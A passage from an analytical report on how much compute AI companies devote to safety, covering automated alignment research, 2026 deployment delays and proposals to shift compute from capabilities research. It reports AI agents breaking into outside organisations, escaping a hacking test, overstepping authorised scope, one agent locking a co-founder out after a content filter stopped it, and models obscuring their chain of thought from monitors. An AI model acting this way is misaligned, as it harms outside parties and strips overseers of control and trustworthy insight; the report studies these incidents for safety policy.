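The factor of 15,000 also overstates the more efficient method's advantage. Claude tried more than 50 solutions before choosing one, and if the others were of similar size, the whole search used about 50 times as many examples as the chosen solution. Scoring each attempt also required a round of simulated conversations, which probably took more compute than the training. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already had some training on alignment-related data. Even so, the experiment suggests that a company could do some safety training with much less compute than it uses now.

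### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The Opus 4.8 experiment is part of a larger project, published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten failures that researchers can already measure:

- deception
- sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong)
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a file or web page)
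- power seeking
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Then five others, all running on Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to fix it. Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it, and a monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read each other's findings before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

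The score for each benchmark is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

If a model tells the truth 40% of the time and training raises this to 88%, the method has closed 80% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%.

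By this measure, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure.

All this took very little compute. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training about 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or $225 at $3 an hour. The work on each failure therefore cost less than $1,200, excluding the literature survey, the monitor and the scoring. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models. The agents cost about $8,000 per model and reduced all ten failures together.

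In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 did the research. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training, because Sonnet 5 used the same kind of simulated conversations to choose its method, and only the ten failures counted.

### The comparison with human researchers

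Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost $128 to run for that long, while a researcher who used the full eight hours allowed would have earned $1,200.

The human participants, however, could not test and improve their ideas. An agent could change a method after seeing it fail, and the final score was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of that advantage is luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of 3 points in their scores, the best would look almost 8 points better than it really was. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's other abilities, a problem the participants might have fixed after one trial. The participants averaged 2.5 years in the field, so they may not represent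 the best researchers at the leading companies.

Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over the human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average across six people's proposals. It also reports that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best person closed about 60% to 70% of the gap, a good result for a single try.

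The project's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which is all the experiments support.

### Could safety research use much more compute?

*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that solutions to AI safety should be ones that improve with more compute. Its title refers to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which observed that general methods able to use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. On this view, a safety method that can't use more compute will fall behind the models it is supposed to control.

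One of the essay's examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer to help a judge spot mistakes it would have missed alone. A longer debate should expose more mistakes. Another example is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. More reasoning should then lead to safer answers.

Debates between models and reasoning about safety rules could both use a lot of compute. If two models each wrote three arguments as long as the original answer, the debate would take at least six times as much writing as the answer itself, so debating 1% of answers would add at least 6% to total output. A model that wrote 300 tokens about its rules before a 1,000-token answer would use 23% of its output on safety. But most of this would happen while serving customers, so it wouldn't count toward the safety share of research compute.

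The essay describes what good methods should be like and doesn't show that existing ones work this way. It says extra compute helps only if the method would be safe with unlimited compute, and leaves that for theorists to establish. One reply describes a case where more compute can do harm. If a developer trains a model for too long to score well with a second model that rates its answers, the scores keep rising while the real quality falls. Extra compute can still help here if the developer uses it for a larger scoring model, which reduces the problem.

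The opposing view is that safety research lacks ideas, people and access to models more than it lacks chips, and Anthropic's remark that safety work often needs less compute supports it. The automated researchers are the best test so far, and the evidence from them partly supports both views. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so a shortage of new human ideas wasn't holding them back on these problems. At $5 an hour for each agent and its share of the training chips, the roughly $30 million Anthropic spent on safety research in its July week could run about 36,000 such agents all week.

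But the agents mostly refined what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, they closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Larger training sets didn't improve their scores. Running thousands more agents might well have produced just more versions of the same few methods.

More compute helps most when a computer can check the answer. METR (2026) cites research that found that, without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing among a model's answers stopped improving after several hundred samples. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that agents given many attempts often produced a correct answer but failed to choose it. The ten failures had benchmarks to check the answers, but there is no automatic checker for many of the most important questions in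 alignment, such as whether a model would behave well when it had a real chance to take control.

For such questions, extra research could even be harmful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading a company to trust an unsafe model. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help. If 100 agents share a mistaken assumption, their agreement is no better evidence than one agent's opinion.

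Anthropic's testing shows that choosing the right test scenarios can matter more than having more compute. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of the misalignment behind the incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The company has since added tests of that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Running the old audits ten times as often would probably not have helped if none of their scenarios resembled that exercise.

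Researchers also need access to models. Most of the automated research used small open models that anyone can download, but one experiment used an early version of Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could supply. An outside researcher with a million dollars' worth of chips could not have done that experiment. Outsiders also lack compute. Hugging Face points out that a single evaluation can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. University groups are therefore limited by both access and compute, while a leading company already has the models and enough chips for thousands of experiments like these.

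Research on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days could change this. Chen and colleagues expect that observing these failures reliably will take many long runs. Suppose researchers tried 150 methods against one such failure and tested each one in 30 week-long runs, with a billion tokens per run. At an average of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $4.5 million, almost 4,000 times the cost for one of the failures in the August study. Doing this for ten such failures would cost $45 million, or about a week and a half of Anthropic's safety research budget at its July rate. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which methods will fail, which would let researchers skip many of the runs.

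## Does alignment, rather than capability, limit what can be deployed?

Some people expect safety to take a growing share of compute because they think AI companies will soon be unable to deploy their best models without it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models become capable enough to do valuable work, such as running experiments for days at a time.
2. People can't trust the models to do this work unwatched.
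3. What a company can deploy next therefore depends on better assurance, meaning evidence that a model will behave as intended and that safeguards will hold if it doesn't.
4. Companies should therefore move resources, including compute, from capabilities to assurance.

"Deployment" here includes a company's use of models inside its own laboratories, where most of the serious incidents of 2026 began.

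### Who holds this view

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to stating the whole argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects AI progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

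In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow capabilities down so that prevention "has time to keep up". The legislation he proposed on 30 November would turn the third step into law by barring companies from training or releasing models above a set level of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

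OpenAI has had a similar rule since 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability during development, the company also needs safeguards for the development itself, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

*The AI slowdown is coming*, from the newsletter Transformer in July, predicts much the same result without anyone planning it. Companies and governments would take a series of precautions, each of which seemed necessary at the time. Models in both the United States and China would then be only as capable as they can be without posing significant risks. This limit would rise as alignment, control and society's defences improved, but more slowly than capabilities rise today.

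### Why a more capable model can be harder to trust

Pachocki's explanation is that alignment training teaches a model how to behave in the situations it covers, but more capable models keep encountering situations it doesn't. Rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning works well on average but depends heavily on what the training covers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits on their actions.

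Developers also train models on text that encourages good behaviour. But later training towards very hard goals can undo this, because the model may learn to bend its principles to allow whatever achieves the goal.

Checking the result is also getting harder. OpenAI relies mostly on reading a model's chain of thought, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

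Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than OpenAI's earlier model Sol. OpenAI still paused work partly because of Astra, since a model that can break into well-defended systems needs to be far more trustworthy than one that can't. Alignment can therefore improve from one model to the next and still become more of a limit on deployment.

A simple calculation makes this clearer. Let *v* be the value of a task after paying for the compute, *q* the chance that the agent causes a serious incident, and *L* the loss if it does. The agent is worth running only if

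*v* > *qL*.

When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July, it found that Claude had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Suppose an agent's tasks are worth $100 each, and one in 47,000 ends in a break-in that costs $10 million. The expected loss is about $213 per task, so the company shouldn't run the agent. A more capable agent whose tasks were worth $200 each wouldn't help if its break-ins also did twice the damage. But a monitor that cost $10 per task and stopped 90% of the first agent's break-ins would reduce the expected loss to about $21 per task and make that agent worth running.

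The $100 and $10 million figures are invented, and the break-in rate comes from security tests, where the risk is much higher than in ordinary use. For a chatbot that helps people write letters, both *q* and *L* are tiny, so companies can deploy it without solving alignment. The third step is plausible mainly for the most capable agents with access to important systems.

### The delays of 2026

A delay supports the third step if better assurance would have ended it sooner. It supports the narrower claim about alignment only if the model's own behaviour caused the delay. Other possible causes include misuse by customers and weak security, which might let someone steal the model or let the model escape.

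**OpenAI's long-running model.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear case of alignment limiting deployment. The company had trained a model to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model was capable enough to be useful from the start, but during limited internal use it failed in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't caught, and OpenAI withdrew access. The company turned these failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. These changes gave OpenAI enough assurance to restore limited access.

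**The August pauses.** In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned frontier run on hold. The Next Web gives two reasons. One was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills. The other was that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, which had no part in the attack, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

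The attack involved both alignment and security, since either a better-aligned agent or a properly sealed test environment would have prevented it. KTVU notes that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening its research systems and attacking them to find weaknesses, so it treated the problem largely as one of security and monitoring. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began rolling out Astra in early September.

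In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU also described the decision as balancing capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that alignment can stop a release, though it comes from press reports rather than a detailed account by OpenAI.

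thezvi reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November, so customers waited weeks rather than years for a newer Astra. The same newsletter quotes a user who says an Astra 6.2 agent took over his company's group of agents and locked a co-founder out of their main interface. The trouble began when a content filter stopped the lead agent. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a company can release a model before fully solving the problem of unauthorised actions.

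On 18 November OpenAI set out safety reviews at successive stages of a model's development. A review schedule is weaker evidence than a shelved model that alignment limits deployment, because every model might pass on time. But it creates more points at which poor safety assurance could delay the company's work, some of them long before a release.

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic probably delayed the release because of concerns about misuse. Transformer lists Mythos among the models that companies held back because they didn't want responsibility for a catastrophe, and reports that a preview version found new ways to attack cryptographic algorithms.

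Amodei announced several measures at Anthropic on 30 November, and they have different causes. The company moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

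Security may have been the main reason. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, already attributed a delay of more than a month to protecting the model's weights from theft. An AI company may need to keep criminals or foreign governments from copying even a very well-behaved model.

Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse by customers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Alignment would help, because Claude would refuse more of the dangerous requests if it always followed its developers' intentions. But better classifiers could end this delay without any change to the model.

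Another measure limits the use of AI to build its own successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The wait gives people time to study a model before it influences the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic also assigned 100 more technical staff to safety.

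If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the current rule would limit each model's research use to safety work for about 15% of the time before the next one appeared. A 90-day wait would cover nearly the whole period. That wouldn't necessarily move much compute to safety, because Anthropic could continue capabilities research with older models.

| Delay | Main cause | What happened next |
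|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Alignment | OpenAI restored limited access |
| OpenAI's August pauses | Alignment, security and dangerous capability | Training resumed and Astra came out |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 by late November |
| Mythos | Probably misuse | Anthropic released it in June |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Security and alignment | Start moved to January or later |
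| General release of Anthropic's new models | Misuse | Still on hold on 30 November |

Better assurance would have shortened all six delays, so the cases support the third step fairly well. They give less support to the idea that alignment alone limits deployment, because alignment was clearly the main cause of only two delays. The companies also kept releasing other models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models on 9 November.

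The delays may still matter more than their length suggests. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. WPXI also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that pace, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

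### Other limits on deployment

An agent that can't finish its work is of little use, even if it is perfectly trustworthy. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. People probably intervened mostly because of ordinary mistakes or missing information rather than unauthorised actions.

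If agents need help at a steady rate and finish half of all six-hour tasks without it, they would finish only about 1% of 40-hour tasks without it. For work that lasts a week, unreliability could therefore limit deployment before alignment does. Unreliability also gives people another reason to watch agents, so the second step of the argument can be true even of a model with no bad intentions.

Unreliability and misalignment are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic said Claude's break-ins appeared to involve a misunderstanding. It had told Claude that the test environment had no internet access, but the environment, run by an outside company, was connected. An agent that believes everything around it is part of an exercise may do serious damage by mistake. A better understanding of its situation, which is partly a capability, might prevent this as effectively as better values would.

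Customers' own organisations can also limit deployment. Transformer reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on a single task because it had integrated AI inefficiently into its work. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said some companies that relied heavily on Anthropic's coding tool ran up very high bills and started looking for an alternative. He has an interest in saying so, but a company that can't control what its agents spend will hesitate to use more of them, however well they behave.

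Chips and power limit deployment too. In July Apple forecast weaker growth partly because AI demand had caused shortages of memory chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the price of AI chips could rise fifteenfold as the leading companies earn more from them, which would price out less valuable uses. Anthropic has also signed costly short-term contracts for capacity, another sign of scarcity.

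Assurance costs more when chips are scarce. If a company with a fixed number of chips adds OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead to all of its work, it can do only five sixths as much of that work. If customers are waiting for capacity, the company pays for the monitors and also loses the revenue from the remaining sixth. Compute shortages and weak assurance can therefore limit deployment at the same time, and easing one makes the other worse.

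Regulation is already a limit in the United States, where, in Transformer's view, a June executive order created a licensing system in practice. In July, Altman said he wasn't sure whether OpenAI would release a model he had shown to senators, and that he was visiting partly to discuss this. A rule that requires proof of safety doesn't really compete with the third step, because a company could satisfy it with better assurance. But if officials are slow or ask for the wrong tests, a model's release could be delayed long after its developer has good evidence that it is safe.

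For ordinary business use, cost and reliability probably limit deployment more than alignment does. For the most capable agents, especially those that help build their successors, the delays of 2026 suggest that assurance now limits deployment, and may well limit it more than anything else.

### People who see no need to slow down

In August, after OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The company may have learned something in between, or its earlier statement may have been partly about competition with OpenAI.

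Google has kept up a fast pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker quotes Google executive Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* similarly contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's fast pace. But both Google and Meta have had the problems that led OpenAI to pause. Meta's Muse broke into another company, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

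Google and Meta may have better safeguards than their rivals, or they may accept more risk. Either way, poor alignment limits deployment only if somebody decides that it should. A company that ignores *qL* in the earlier calculation, perhaps because other people would bear most of the loss, is limited only by capability until an incident or a regulator makes it reconsider.

President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Others fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is defence, because companies will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against other people's dangerous AI. On this view, delay also carries safety risks, although Pachocki says defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

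Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The New York Times that a single benevolent superintelligence couldn't possibly be aligned with everyone at once. If he is right, using more compute to align one model won't settle disagreements about what it should do. Companies could still check whether an agent stays within the limits its user set, and most of the 2026 cases required only that.

### Do the companies want regulation for their own benefit?

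Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video startup, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that the established laboratories would write for themselves. He argues that rules aimed at frontier companies with large legal teams would close the market to anyone behind them. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay is much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its work is good enough to continue. The delayed model wouldn't have earned money for some time, and the models customers were already paying for came out on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The blog notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought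 of the essay, but they clearly weren't alarmed.

Some evidence points the other way. The prospectus mentioned the delay before the listing and warned that safety measures could slow the company's gains and cost it revenue. A false statement there would carry legal risk, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Rules that apply only above a capability threshold would also bind Anthropic and OpenAI before they affected a startup, although they could make it harder for the startup to catch up later.

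OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on capability, and has backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Altman acknowledged in July that companies needed to find a way to pace development that didn't feel like regulatory capture (companies controlling their own regulator) or collusion. An independent regulator with access to companies' records would partly answer the charge of regulatory capture. Whether Amodei benefits from the rules is separate from whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its limits, and the incidents are better evidence about alignment than anyone's motives are.

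Some critics think the companies are doing far too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's example can push its rivals towards better practices, but considers even Anthropic's own standard badly inadequate.

### Would more compute relieve the bottleneck?

A company held back by poor assurance may not gain much by giving safety work more chips. In the 2026 cases, companies mostly spent their time securing systems, designing new tests, improving monitors and waiting. Monitoring uses a lot of compute, and OpenAI also ran smaller training jobs and evaluations in August to test its safeguards. But engineers had to redesign the research systems first, and extra chips wouldn't have replaced that work.

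Suppose the safety work before a release takes 12 weeks, and a fraction *c* of that time consists of waiting for computations that would go *k* times as fast with *k* times as many chips. The new time is

12 × (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*) weeks.

If *c* is 25%, ten times as much compute reduces the wait to 9.3 weeks, and no amount of compute could reduce it below 9. If *c* is 75%, the same increase reduces it to 3.9 weeks. So the fourth step is much stronger if most safety work is limited by compute.

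Automation could raise *c*. If agents take over more of the designing, testing and reviewing, compute replaces human effort, and a company can speed up progress by running more agents. Pachocki hopes for this. OpenAI has chosen not to concentrate on improving its models' mathematics because he considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Agents can already do useful alignment research where a computer can score the results, but more compute has helped less where a computer can't score them.

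Pachocki's own account also contains a reason for doubt. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training generalises to new situations and probably won't develop one soon without more powerful AI. Because the shortage is of ideas, compute would help only indirectly, by creating models that might produce them, and those models would themselves need assurance.

He adds that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models could reason in text. If this continues, moving compute out of capabilities research could sometimes slow alignment too. OpenAI might get more safety from a research project that improves both capabilities and alignment than from one that counts only as safety.

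Amodei and his critics disagree partly about how hard the remaining problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. thezvi calls this a belief in operational excellence, and agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If that also holds for later models, careful engineering, more staff and more monitoring could relieve much of the bottleneck.

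Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it won't hold. On his view, the shortage is mainly of time, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up their work, and making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

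Time and compute are partly linked, because when Anthropic postpones a pretraining run, it frees the chips the run would have used. It could give them to safety researchers, or use them for customers or other capabilities experiments. A pause doesn't by itself give safety more compute, as with the chips that OpenAI moved off Astra in August. Human review is a further limit. The 14-day wait exists so that people can study a new model, and a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would last just as long however many chips a company had. More compute would let the company run more tests in that time, but people would then have more results to read.

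## What shares have been promised or proposed, and what became of the promises?

OpenAI made the best-known promise on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The company planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

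### OpenAI's 20%

Because of the words "to date", the pledge was a share of a fixed stock, which becomes a smaller part of the company's compute as the company grows. If total compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the share after *t* years is 20% / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and tripled its total every year:

| Years after the pledge | Total compute | Share if safety always has 20 units | Share if safety always has 5 units |
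|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 0.2% | 0.06% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI meant 20% in total, spread evenly over the four years, but the promise was ambiguous. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to one source, nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

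Press accounts made the pledge sound larger than it was. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases. The columnist in Mint later shortened it to 20% of the company's computing power, but a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned at the time would have cost far more than what it had pledged.

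Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. Its compute came from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

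Leike resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members elsewhere. Most of Kahn's sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, a job Altman soon regained. One said the problem had existed from the start.

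OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a post on X and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* likewise describes Altman as avoiding an argument with Leike. In these accounts, neither Altman nor Brockman disputes the claim about compute.

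The sources spoke anonymously, partly because they feared losing their shares in the company, so readers can't check what they knew. But there were six of them, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. A later figure, from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, is harder to assess. It puts the team's allocation at 1% to 2% of compute. If that means OpenAI's compute in spring 2024, it could be compatible with the least generous version of the pledge, because at the growth rate in the table, 5 units would have been about 2% of the total after ten months.

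OpenAI could also argue that it made the pledge to a research problem rather than a team, since the announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. The four years don't end until July 2027, and by then OpenAI may well have used the promised amount without trying to keep the promise. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents in July 2023, the pledged fifth was 20,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million by the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research. Five per cent of that research compute would be around 45,000 H100-equivalents. The shift to safety that Mark Chen described in September 2026 could therefore be larger than the whole 2023 pledge, even though it is a much smaller percentage.

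### A third of research budgets

In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued mainly that companies were racing to build more capable and independent systems while safety research lagged far behind. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They also thought research breakthroughs were needed on some problems, such as overseeing systems that outperform people and making models reliable in unfamiliar situations.

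A third of a budget is different from a third of compute, since a budget also pays salaries. But a company could hardly reach the target without giving safety a lot of compute. If compute makes up two thirds of its research budget and safety gets 6% of that compute, safety would need 88% of the rest of the budget to reach a third.

No leading laboratory has published a safety share near a third. Anthropic's 6% would have to rise more than fivefold to reach that level. If its total compute spending stayed the same, the amount spent on safety would rise from around $30 million a week to about $167 million. Anthropic's definition of safety is probably narrower than the one in *Science*, which includes ethical use, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

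### Proposals to move compute out of capabilities research

The main proposals of 2026 concentrate on reducing capabilities research. Dean and Larsen illustrate theirs with two versions of the same company:

| Use of compute | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% | −46 |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% | +32 |
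| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Research with little benefit to capabilities | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

Customers get about 70% of the compute that the company frees. If all the research in the fourth row were safety research, safety and the classifiers together would rise from 8% of compute to 22%. Most of the growth in classifier compute would come from having more customers to check, since the overhead rises only from 19% to 21% of customer inference.

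Even so, the company would meet a one-third target for research compute. Capabilities research would take 19 points, not counting the one point of customer use that feeds into training, and other research would take 11 points, or 37% of the two combined. Other research would grow less than threefold, but its share of research compute would rise more than sixfold because capabilities research would shrink so much.

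Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use it to set up more lasting rules. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

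The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a plan in response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move compute and staff out of that research.

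Those resources could go to diffusion, which means getting existing AI into wider use, or to safety, including defences elsewhere in society. A company could satisfy the plan by giving everything to customers, so the safety share might not rise. IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today. It also argues that concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree about the speed of automated research. Someone who doubts that a dangerous speed-up is possible gives up little by agreeing to act if one happens.

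Anthropic has mentioned reserving compute for safety and capping the compute that AI research agents may use. These measures could conflict, because safety probably gets a larger share of agent-driven research (12% in July) than of research as a whole (6%). If agents drive 20 of every 100 units of research compute and a cap halves that, safety would lose 1.2 of its 6 units, or 20%, while capabilities research would lose 8.8 of its 94 units, or about 9%. A cap would therefore need an exemption for safety work, like the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research.

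The AI Futures Project, where Dean and Larsen published their plan, has proposed minimum shares of compute for both customers and transparent safety research. The compute for safety would then come from capabilities research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, notes this proposal in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and compares taking compute from capabilities research with taking it from customers.

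In Gan's model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe without burdening customers too much or delaying any new capability past a deadline. If a company going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

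This result does not necessarily contradict Dean and Larsen, who would give customers far more compute, because Gan's deadlines rule out the long delay they mainly want. The result also depends on how much one assumes extra compute improves safety. If safety research mainly lacks ideas or time, taking chips from customers would achieve much less than the model predicts.

### How much slower would research go?

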